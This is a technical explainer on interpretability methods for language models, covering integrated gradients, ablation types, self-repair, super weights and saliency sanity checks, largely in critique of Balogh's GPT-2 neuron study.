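Balogh also followed single prompts step by step. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model favours "moon" before the last MLP. It favours "the" once he adds the Core neurons, and "moon" again once he adds the remaining neurons. Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. But the network adds all the neurons at once, so the intermediate stages depend on the order he chose.

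### Why did removing the top scorers help?

If we raise one neuron at a time from zero, a positive IG score means that zeroing that neuron alone lowers the probability of the answer. This doesn't explain how zeroing the top 20 together could raise it.

The ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores. Neurons with large negative scores, which lower the answer's probability, would then rank near the top, and removing them would raise the probability, as IG predicts.

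Balogh also scaled the whole layer together, which can give a neuron's score the wrong sign for predicting the effect of ablating that neuron, as in the earlier example with $a$ and $b$.

The 20 neurons could also be interacting. Suppose that only "Paris", "the" and "a" are possible, and that all three have a logit of 0, so "Paris" has a probability of 33%. One neuron is lowering "the" by 1 and raising "a" by 1.5. A second neuron is lowering "a" by 1 and raising "the" by 1.5. If we zero only the first neuron, "the" goes up to 1 and "a" down to −1.5, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 25%. By symmetry, it falls by the same amount if we zero only the second, so each neuron has a positive one-neuron score. But if we zero both, "the" and "a" both end up at −0.5, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 45%.

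There is a limit to what interactions like this can do. After the last MLP, only the normalising step and the softmax remain. If we hold the normalising step fixed, the log-probability of the answer is a concave function of the activations, so it never rises above its tangent:

$$\ln p(h - v) \;\le\; \ln p(h) - \nabla \ln p(h) \cdot v$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activations, and $v$ is the same vector with every entry except those of the 20 neurons set to zero. Whenever zeroing the 20 neurons raises $p$, the term $\nabla \ln p(h) \cdot v$ must be negative. This term is gradient times activation, summed over the 20 neurons. So on the 17 prompts where the probability rose, these neurons were together already lowering the answer's probability at their actual activations, unless the normalising step caused the rise. Computing the gradient at those activations would have been enough to show this,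 without an integral.

Balogh doesn't say in the paper which path he used or whether he ranked neurons by absolute value. The code he links to is the obvious place to check, but his description of the neurons suggests that he ignored the sign. Three of the eight recurring neurons (N1611, N2044 and N2910) belong to the Core, which he says pushes towards function words. If so, they should mostly lower the probability of an answer like "Paris" and get negative scores. A signed ranking would then be unlikely to put each of them in the top 20 on at least 16 of 20 prompts.

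Dai and colleagues' threshold excludes neurons with negative scores. If Balogh ignored the sign, many of his 20 neurons would not have qualified as knowledge neurons, and the knockout would not be evidence against their method. If he ranked by signed scores on the joint path, the problem is more serious for IG, because the scores predicted the wrong direction for the group's combined effect.

The question would be easy to settle by zeroing each of the 3,072 neurons alone, and then zeroing the positive and negative ones as separate groups. The exact effects can be calculated quickly because no later layers need to run again.

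### Neurons that turn down confidence

The normalising step matters for several of these neurons. Before computing the logits, the network divides the final vector by a measure of its size. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, identifies six neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small that act mainly through this division. The paper calls them entropy neurons because they change how spread out the model's probabilities are. Five of the six (N584, N1611, N2123, N2378 and N2910) are among Balogh's 27, and two of those five are among the eight that kept appearing.

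Entropy neurons have large output weights, but they write in directions that the final matrix maps to almost zero. Their main effect is to make the vector longer. The network then divides the vector by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together. If the logits of two possible tokens are 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both logits lowers it to 73%, and the ranking stays the same.

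To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the divisor free to change and with it held fixed. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for the entropy neurons. They also gave the model passages that repeated themselves, which make it very confident. Preventing N2378 from rising above its average level in the first half of the passage cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

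They interpret N2378 as a hedge, which makes the model do slightly worse when its prediction is right but prevents large losses when it is confident and wrong. This suggests another explanation for a puzzle in Balogh's results. Removing his top 20 neurons helps with facts, but removing the 20 neurons of the Core, Differentiators and Specialists raises perplexity on ordinary text by 2.1%. He suggests that the layer is tuned to predict function words at the expense of rarer factual answers. But removing a hedge would also raise the probability of answers the model already favours and increase its loss when it is confident and wrong.

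The hedge can't explain every case, because "Paris" ranked only fifth on his France prompt, and making the model more confident could lower the probability of a fifth-ranked token.

The two papers also conflict over whether the last MLP helps when all seven consensus neurons are active. In one, the MLP lowers the probability of the correct next token by 2.0 points on average in these cases, and Balogh calls it counterproductive there. In the March paper, however, removing the MLP from such tokens raises perplexity by 10.1%. Perplexity penalises very low probabilities heavily, so a layer that prevents them can improve perplexity even if it lowers the correct token's average probability. Balogh reports the knockout only as a change in probability.

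### Is "control" the right word?

Balogh says that the top-scoring neurons have high gradients "because they are control points". Elsewhere in the paper, he calls the routing program diagnostic rather than causal. He compares neuron N2123 to a vote counter because it shows the layer's routing without determining it. Zeroing N2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%.

These statements are partly about different neurons, since N2123 isn't one of the eight that kept scoring highly. The top 20 neurons on each prompt clearly have an effect as a group. But the evidence that the named routing neurons control the layer is weak, because zeroing the 20 he tested together raises perplexity by 2.1%, compared with 16.9% for removing the whole MLP.

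"Routing" is also an odd description of what a neuron in the last MLP does. The neurons in one layer work in parallel, so N2123 can't switch the others on. No later attention head or MLP can use their output, so each neuron can only add its vector to the final sum. A highway sign works because drivers further along the road act on it, but only the normalising step and the softmax follow this layer.

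"Suppressor" is a better word for most of what Balogh describes, such as the Differentiators, which lower wrong candidates. The entropy neurons are closer to gates because they effectively multiply signals from other components, but they scale all the answers up or down together. Neither role requires a neuron to store the capital of France, so his main point could still be right even if "routing" is the wrong name for what these neurons do.

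### Other models

The study seems to have no independent replication or published reply so far. In March, Balogh looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large and didn't find it. However, he tested the neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 has different weights in a different model, so his result is almost no evidence about whether those models have a similar structure. In April, Balogh predicted that larger models would have such a structure in their last MLP, but he hasn't tested this.

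The closest comparison for the knockout is the GPT-J experiment by Huang and colleagues, where zeroing the selected neurons usually lowered the probability of the right answer. They got the opposite result perhaps because they didn't restrict the search to the last layer.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in other models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B, though the effect was weaker in Pythia and Gemma. So high-scoring neurons that mainly adjust confidence could be common in last layers. Repeating the overlap, knockout and transplant tests on the MLP of layer 10 would be more informative about stored facts.

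## Ablation: what removing a component shows and what it misses

When Balogh zeroed the top-scoring neurons in GPT-2's last MLP, the right answer usually became more likely. This was hard to interpret, partly because zeroing a neuron does more than delete the information it carries. Every component has to output some value, so removing one means replacing its output with a different value, and the effect depends on the value we choose.

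### Choosing a replacement value

Different types of ablation measure different things. Li and Janson (2024) compare the common types in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and propose a new one, optimal ablation.

| Type of ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | How does the output change if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | How much does the output depend on the way this prompt differs from the average one? |
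| Resample | Its value on another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if the component acts as it would on an unrelated prompt? |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt, such as one with different names | How much does the output depend on the detail that differs? |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's outputs least across a set of prompts | How well could the model do if this component told it nothing about the prompt? |

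Choosing a replacement value is much like choosing a baseline for IG. Zero ablation includes the contribution a component makes equally on every prompt, and mean ablation excludes it. If a gate is 1 on every prompt about a capital, zeroing it removes the whole answer, but replacing it with its average over those prompts changes nothing. If the gate is instead open for France and shut for Germany, mean ablation has an effect. Mean ablation can therefore filter out gates that are equally open on every prompt in the set, but the result depends on which prompts the set contains. If we add prompts about soup, on which the first gate is shut, its average falls below 1 and mean ablation has an effect.

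### Damage from the replacement itself

Suppose a component has a value $a$ of 1 on a prompt about France and −1 on a prompt about Germany. The logit of "Paris" is $2 + 2a$, the logit of "Berlin" is $2 - 2a$, and no other answers are possible. On the France prompt, "Paris" has a probability of 98%. If we replace $a$ with its average, 0, the probability falls to 50%, as we would expect from a model with no information about the country. If we replace it with its value from the Germany prompt, the probability falls to 2%, because the model now has the wrong information rather than none.

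Li and Janson call the first kind of damage deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing also includes giving the component a value it never takes on real text. In the example, mean ablation sets $a$ to 0, a value it has on neither prompt. Suppose a later layer uses only the size of $a$, so that another logit equals $4|a|$. This logit is 4 on both prompts, and mean ablation lowers it to 0, even though the size of $a$ does not depend on the country.

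Zeroing can even strengthen the signal that we want to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, work with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the attribute they assert. If a neuron has the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, we can place any replacement value $v$ on a scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}$$

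On this scale, the neuron's actual value is +1, its value on the partner statement is −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither statement, is 0. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zeroing it puts the true statement at −3, well past the value for a false statement. But it puts the false statement at +3, so the neuron now signals "false" three times as strongly as before. Averaging the effect of zeroing over both kinds of statement therefore combines two opposite interventions.

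Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. Let $L(x, a)$ be the difference between the model's normal output on prompt $x$ and its output when we fix the component at $a$. Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest average difference, which Li and Janson find by gradient descent. No method that ignores the prompt can do less damage, because such a method amounts to drawing constants at random, and the average over several constants can't be lower than the best of them:

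$$\min_a \mathbb{E}_x[L(x,a)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_a\,\mathbb{E}_x[L(x,a)]$$

One test compared ablation methods in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The methods also ranked components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which replaced the names in the prompt with other names, was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

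Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage that the older methods measure. This is true if we only care about information that varies between prompts, but a component may also add something useful that is the same on every prompt. Zeroing the component removes that contribution, and it seems odd to call the resulting damage spoofing. Optimal ablation also depends on the set of prompts. If all of them were about France, the best constant might be a vector that promotes "Paris", and the component that normally supplies "Paris" would look unimportant.

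### Two components that do the same work

Every type of ablation can miss a component when another one does the same work. The simplest example of such redundancy is an output that two components can each bring to its maximum:

$$y = \min(1,\, a + b), \qquad a = b = 1$$

To calculate the IG scores from a baseline of zero, we scale both together, so that $a = b = \alpha$ and $y = \min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and 0 after that, so

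$$\text{IG}_a = 1 \times \int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \text{IG}_b = 0.5$$

Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves $y$ at 1, because the other is enough. Removing both lowers $y$ to 0. Someone who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, whereas IG splits the credit equally between them.

This works only because we scaled both components together. If we scale one at a time, both scores are 0, as with zero ablation.

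We can measure the interaction between two components by subtracting their separate effects from their joint effect. For $a$ and $b$ this gives $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. For a gate and its signal the result is negative, because removing either one alone removes the whole output. In their review of such experiments, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that when components interact, a component's importance depends on which others are present.

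Ablating every combination of neurons would reveal redundancy, but there are far too many to test. GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million pairs, and testing pairs would not be enough if a fact had three or more backups.

### Self-repair

Removing a component from a language model often causes later components to make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The first known case was in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, where three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the end of the prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the logit of the right name exceeds that of the other name. This margin is normally 2.57, and removing all three name movers changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum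 of their separate effects.

To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start with a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the right token. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount. Self-repair is the difference between what happens and this prediction:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

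For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Self-repair can be large when models recall facts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the layers' outputs with values from other prompts. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of the recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer but lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a small ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant.

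Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair on ordinary text when they ablated single heads in several model families. A model could compensate fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on another, and sometimes the repair was larger than the loss.

Part of this compensation comes from the normalising step. Ablating a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the network divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 12, of which a head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head makes all the logits 5% larger. The new logit is $(12 - 0.5) \times 1.05 = 12.075$, slightly higher than before, even though the head was helpful. In one head of a small model, Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation shortened the vector on every token they examined, compared with 91% of tokens for resample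 ablation. Averaged over many layers, the normalising step made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they say this is only a rough guide.

This is relevant to Balogh's knockout, which used zero ablation in the last layer. Repeating the knockout with the divisor held fixed would show how much of the rise came from the change in length.

### Is it really repair?

Despite its name, self-repair can appear in the measurements without any component detecting the damage and compensating for it. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By the formula above, $0.7x$ has been repaired, although the second component is following the same rule as before.

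Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they moved the one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict along the scale from +1 to −1 and measured what 81 later neurons and directions contributed. The contributions of 68 of these changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of the 68 opposed it. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. A counterweight pushes against the signal in the intact model and pushes less when the signal is weakened.

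The straight lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate points that Ahmad and colleagues had not used for fitting. But many smooth curves would have passed this test, because those points lay between the fitted ones. Ahmad and colleagues had also chosen the 81 components because their output weights favour or oppose words for truth and falsehood, so we can't tell how common counterweights are among other components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two heads that normally suppress names account for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small after the name movers are removed. This supports the counterweight explanation for part of the effect, but other explanations may account for the rest.

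If a later component always cancels 70% of what a head writes, the head's net contribution to the output is small, and ablation measures it correctly. But if a backup component switches on only when the head is missing, ablation underestimates the head's contribution, because the head produces the whole effect on its own in the intact model.

IG doesn't help in the second case. Let $y = a + b$, where $a$ is 1 and $b$ is a later component that computes $\max(0, 1 - a)$. In the intact network, $b$ is 0. If we scale $a$ up from zero, $b$ falls by as much as $a$ rises, so $y$ stays at 1 and the IG score of $a$ is 0. The score of $b$ is also 0, because its actual value and its baseline are both 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network cannot always distinguish a backup like $b$ from a component that does nothing.

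One way to find backup components is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the components it might be backing up, and then rank the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows. In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation, 58% for a version of integrated gradients, and 50% for guessing. The double-ablation figure fell to 40% when the heads removed first were replaced with other sets of three that did similar damage.

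The 94% is probably somewhat inflated, since researchers originally identified the backups by a similar comparison before and after removing the name movers. The method also works only if we already know the main components. Someone checking that a model no longer holds a fact could use the method to look for backups to the neurons they erased, but it wouldn't find a separate copy that was already active before the erasure.

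### Ye's comparison of gradients and ablation

Researchers can ablate every component of a small network and compare the results with a gradient score. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers with four layers, each with four heads and an MLP, for 20 components in total. One set of networks learned to reverse a sequence of numbers and the other to sort it. Ye trained the networks on sequences of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on sequences of 8 to 11.

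The gradient score was the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Unlike integrated gradients (IG), this score measures sensitivity to weights instead of activations, has no baseline or path, and is never negative, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about IG.

Ye compared this score with the loss of accuracy after mean ablation. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten networks. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34.

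Ye then picked out the components on which the two rankings disagreed by at least six places. "Gradient Bloats" rank much higher by gradient than by ablation, and most of them were heads in the early layers. "Hidden Heroes" rank much higher by ablation, and many were heads in the last layer. Removing the two most extreme components of each kind changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

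| Components removed | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top two Hidden Heroes | −36.4 | −13.9 |
| Top two Gradient Bloats | −10.1 | −25.4 |

On the sorting task, removing the components that seemed unimportant under single ablation did more damage than removing those that seemed essential, though the results varied widely between networks. So the gradient score may have been right about these components as a group, and single ablation may have been misleading. This weakens Ye's conclusion that gradients fail to identify what matters.

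The paper also reports that removing one Bloat lowered sorting accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all the Bloats in a network together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but 14 is the joint drop divided by the average single drop. By this calculation, four components that don't interact would give a ratio of 4. It is fairer to compare the joint drop with the sum of the single drops. Ye counts 35 Bloats among the attention heads of the ten sorting networks, or 3.5 per network, so their single drops would add up to about 11 points. The joint drop is roughly four times that, and less if some MLPs were Bloats too.

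The interaction isn't present in every network. In one, removing a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14. There must have been at least two Bloats, so the single drops added up to at least 18 points, more than the joint drop. In another network, the single drops averaged about zero, but joint removal lowered accuracy from 73% to zero.

Ye attributes the large joint drops to redundancy, with each Bloat compensating for the loss of another. The drops could also result from how Ye measured accuracy, since a sequence counted as correct only if every number was right. Suppose the correct number's logit is 1 higher than the next highest, and removing any of three heads lowers this lead by 0.4. Removing one head leaves the answer correct, but removing all three makes it wrong, even though none of them compensates for another. Measuring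 changes in logits as well as accuracy would help separate these explanations.

### Large effects without storage

Ablation can miss components that matter. It can also produce a large effect for a component that stores nothing about the answer.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time to see whether it could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 kept all three from starting. Removing any one of the other 385 kept one or two games from starting, and some of these transistors affected only Donkey Kong.

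Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call these Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happens to need and the other two don't. The processor reads each game's instructions from memory, so none of its transistors stores Donkey Kong.

A transistor can therefore have a large effect on one behaviour and none on the others tested without storing anything specific to that behaviour. Testing more games would probably have revealed other uses for the same transistor. A neuron that affects "Paris" but not ten other answers could be a similar case. The comparison is limited because a processor has a separate memory, while a network's weights both process and store information.

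An even larger effect can come from a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one in an early MLP of Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. They compared setting it to zero with removing 7,000 other unusually large weights:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
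| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Removing the weight also damages almost everything else the model does, and a single number could not store all those answers. So the large effect does not show that the weight stores the fact that winter is cold.

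Yu and colleagues found that the weight produces a huge activation that stays in the residual stream through the later layers, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. Restoring this activation after removing the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Together, the weight and its activation help keep common words unlikely. Without the weight, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose tenfold. In the terms used here, the weight is a control point that acts partly as a suppressor.

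When a component's activation hardly changes between prompts, replacing it with its average should do little damage, while setting it to zero should do a lot. So if zero ablation does much more damage than mean ablation, the component's importance may have little to do with the particular prompt.

Later work confirms the effect and shows that it varies between models. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them, by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead and saw no measurable effect. This shows that size alone doesn't identify a super weight, though those five models may still have some. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel of LLaDA-8B,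 a model that doesn't write strictly from left to right, made it produce repetitive loops, while removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B only slightly lowered its accuracy. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar concentration in models that divide each layer's work among many MLPs, a few of which are crucial.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether training such important weights is a good way to teach a model something new. They trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on school science questions. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, which is about what guessing would give. Training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised it from 61% to 64%. Most of the weights in the first group were chosen for their size, so perhaps few of them were true super weights. Still, the result is evidence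 against choosing where to edit a model by finding where damage affects it most.

Super weights affect almost every prompt, so testing a few unrelated prompts would expose them. The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found for true and false statements are harder to rule out because they carry relevant information. In Llama-3-8B, they replaced the activation of a single neuron in layer 18 with its value on the opposite statement. The margin between the right and wrong verdicts, summed over the true and false statements, fell from 7.78 to 3.67. This neuron helps signal whether a statement is true, for statements about many subjects. Like the Obama neuron, it adds the same direction each time, so it can't contain all the facts needed for those verdicts. It must receive the result from components that compared the statement with information stored in the model.

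### Reading IG and ablation together

IG and single ablation fail in different ways, so it is worth computing both. With the IG scores taken from a baseline of zero, scaling whole layers, the combinations suggest different explanations:

| IG score | Effect of zeroing the component alone | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The output depends on the component, which could be a gate, a suppressor, an address carrier or a content store |
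| High | Small | Another active component does the same work, or the score comes from gradients near the baseline |
| Low | Large | The component is a gate that opens early on the path |
| Low | Small | The component is irrelevant, is a dormant backup, or has one |

Ablation directly tests what happens when we change a component in the working network. It can expose an IG score with the wrong sign, and removing components in groups can reveal redundancy. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation also helps separate what a component does on every prompt from what it does on the prompt being studied.

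But the claim that a neuron stores a fact is about components in the first row of the table, where both measures are high. Removing such a neuron would lower the probability of "Paris" whether its weights supply "Paris" or it only triggers a lookup of France in later layers. To distinguish these cases, we need to know what the neuron contributes when the question changes, and whether the answer changes too.

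## Sanity checks for attribution scores

Before asking what a high-scoring neuron contributes on other prompts, it makes sense to check whether its score depends on anything the network learned. Researchers developed such checks for saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its attribution score, and most can be adapted to neurons.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

A saliency map that outlines the bird in a photograph does not by itself show that the network used the bird. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the bird without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested whether saliency maps change when the network changes.

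Their weight-randomisation test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, one block of layers at a time, until nothing learned remains. (This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an image-recognition network.)
4. At each stage, compare the new map with the original, for example by the rank correlation between the pixels' scores.

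In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

The label-randomisation test compares maps from two networks of the same design on the same test images. One network is trained with the true labels. The other is trained with shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of them right, which it can only do by memorising them. If a map reflects how images relate to their true labels, the two networks' maps should differ.

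| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed: the map changed substantially |
| GradCAM (gradients at the last convolutional layer) | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation (discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) | Failed: the map hardly changed when the weights did |
| Guided GradCAM (GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Failed |
| IG, and gradient times input | Mixed: the signs changed, but the outline of the object remained |

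For IG on Inception, the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. But when they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks.

This happens because IG multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input $x$ and its baseline $x'$. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the score of pixel $i$ is $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$. (The paper gives half this amount, but scores half as large would not satisfy completeness.) With random weights, the scores form a noisy copy of the image.

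Two attribution maps can be strongly correlated even when their gradients are unrelated. Suppose half the pixels are black, the other half are equally bright, and the baseline is black. We compute two maps using independent random gradients. The black pixels score zero in both because they match the baseline. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.86 if we use the absolute values of the scores, and 0 if we keep the signs.

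A ranking of neurons by absolute attribution score can partly reflect which neurons are active. With a baseline of zero, a barely active neuron gets a score near zero unless the gradient is very large, while a very active neuron tends to get a large positive or negative score.

### Criticisms of the randomisation tests

A map could stay the same after randomisation because it was right both times. Each image in the MNIST dataset contains only a handwritten digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too.

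Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to test it. They propose averaging the comparison over several tasks that could include the same image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. If the only task is ordinary digit recognition, this reduces to the original test.

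They then designed tasks where the right map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect this. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In a third, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation now produced maps that changed with the network and highlighted the relevant object, although guided backpropagation had failed the original test.

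The evidence is mainly example maps, and Yona and Greenfeld didn't test IG. Still, it shows that a method can fail on one task without being insensitive to the weights in general. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) draws the same conclusion and adds that a failure may reflect how strongly the network's architecture shapes its output. However, the failure is informative about the task where it happened, because a map that looks the same before and after training can't show what training changed.

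Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and much of the pattern in their activations persists through the randomised layers, so even a faithful map may keep some of its structure. The test also favours noisy methods, so a method that assigned random scores each time would pass perfectly.

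In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) responded by modifying the test in two ways. One version averages maps over slightly noisy copies of the input. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes after all the weights are randomised, instead of how similar it stays. These changes address the noise problem, but even a perfect version of the test could show only that scores depend on the weights, not that the highest-scoring weights store the answer.

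### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) used retraining to address Sundararajan and colleagues' worry that a network may react to an altered image only because it looks strange. They replaced the top-scoring pixels of every training and test image with an average value, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If the scores pick out informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does when random pixels are replaced.

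Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and IG did no better than random removal. Some methods that combined the squares of many noisy maps did much better.

This is a poor result for IG, but the test measures whether the removed pixels held information that was available nowhere else in the image, while IG is meant to measure what one particular network used. Suppose the label is printed in two corners of every image, and the original network uses only the left one. IG correctly gives that corner the highest score. After we erase it, the new network learns to use the right corner, and its accuracy does not fall.

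Retraining a language model on the full data would teach it the erased facts again. A more useful test, which Guo and colleagues ran, is to retrain it only on other facts and see whether the erased ones return. They might return if the edit only closed a gate that both sets of facts share.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what scores can tell us. Suppose we want to know whether a small increase in an input would raise the output, and we use a test that looks only at the attribution scores. Its sensitivity is the probability that it says "yes" when the right answer is yes, for the network where it does worst. Its specificity is the same for "no". Under the theorem's conditions,

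$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A biased coin that lands on "yes" with probability $q$ has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1 - q$, which add up to 1. So in the worst case, the test is no better than flipping such a coin.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including IG and the Shapley value. It also requires that networks in the class being studied can behave differently near the actual input and still get the same scores, which is true of most classes of neural networks.

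A single neuron shows why the theorem holds. Let the neuron's activation be 1 and its baseline 0. In one network, the output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. In another, it rises to 1.2 when the activation is 0.8 and then falls to 1. By completeness, the neuron scores 1 in both. But raising its activation slightly increases the output of the first network and lowers that of the second. If a test for whether the output increases uses only the score, it must return "yes" with the same probability $q$ for both networks, so its sensitivity is at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1 - q$. The full proof covers several inputs and uses linearity as well.

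IG can still be useful despite the theorem. In this example, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of setting the neuron to zero. The theorem concerns the worst case, so scores may still usually be informative for the networks people actually train. It also doesn't apply to tests that run the network again with changed inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once we know what question we want to answer.

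The same reasoning applies to storage. In the earlier example with one gate and ten signals, no test that uses only the France prompt, including zero ablation, can show whether the information about France comes from the signals or the gate.

### The same checks for neurons

Several of these checks have a version for neurons. Passing them makes a score more credible, but a gate can pass most of them.

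| Check | Problem it can reveal | Would a gate pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with random neurons that are equally active | The score only reflects a strong activation | Yes |
| Compare with an untrained network | The score comes from the network's wiring | Yes, if we look at signed scores |
| Test unrelated facts | The neuron affects everything | Only if it is closed for those facts |
| Try other baselines | The score reflects a constant contribution | Only if its value differs from the baseline |
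| Use more integration steps | The score is a numerical error | Yes |

Suppose a gate and a random neuron have the same activation. If the gate lets through signals that add 4 to the logit of "Paris" and the random neuron adds only 0.4, the gate gets a much higher attribution score.

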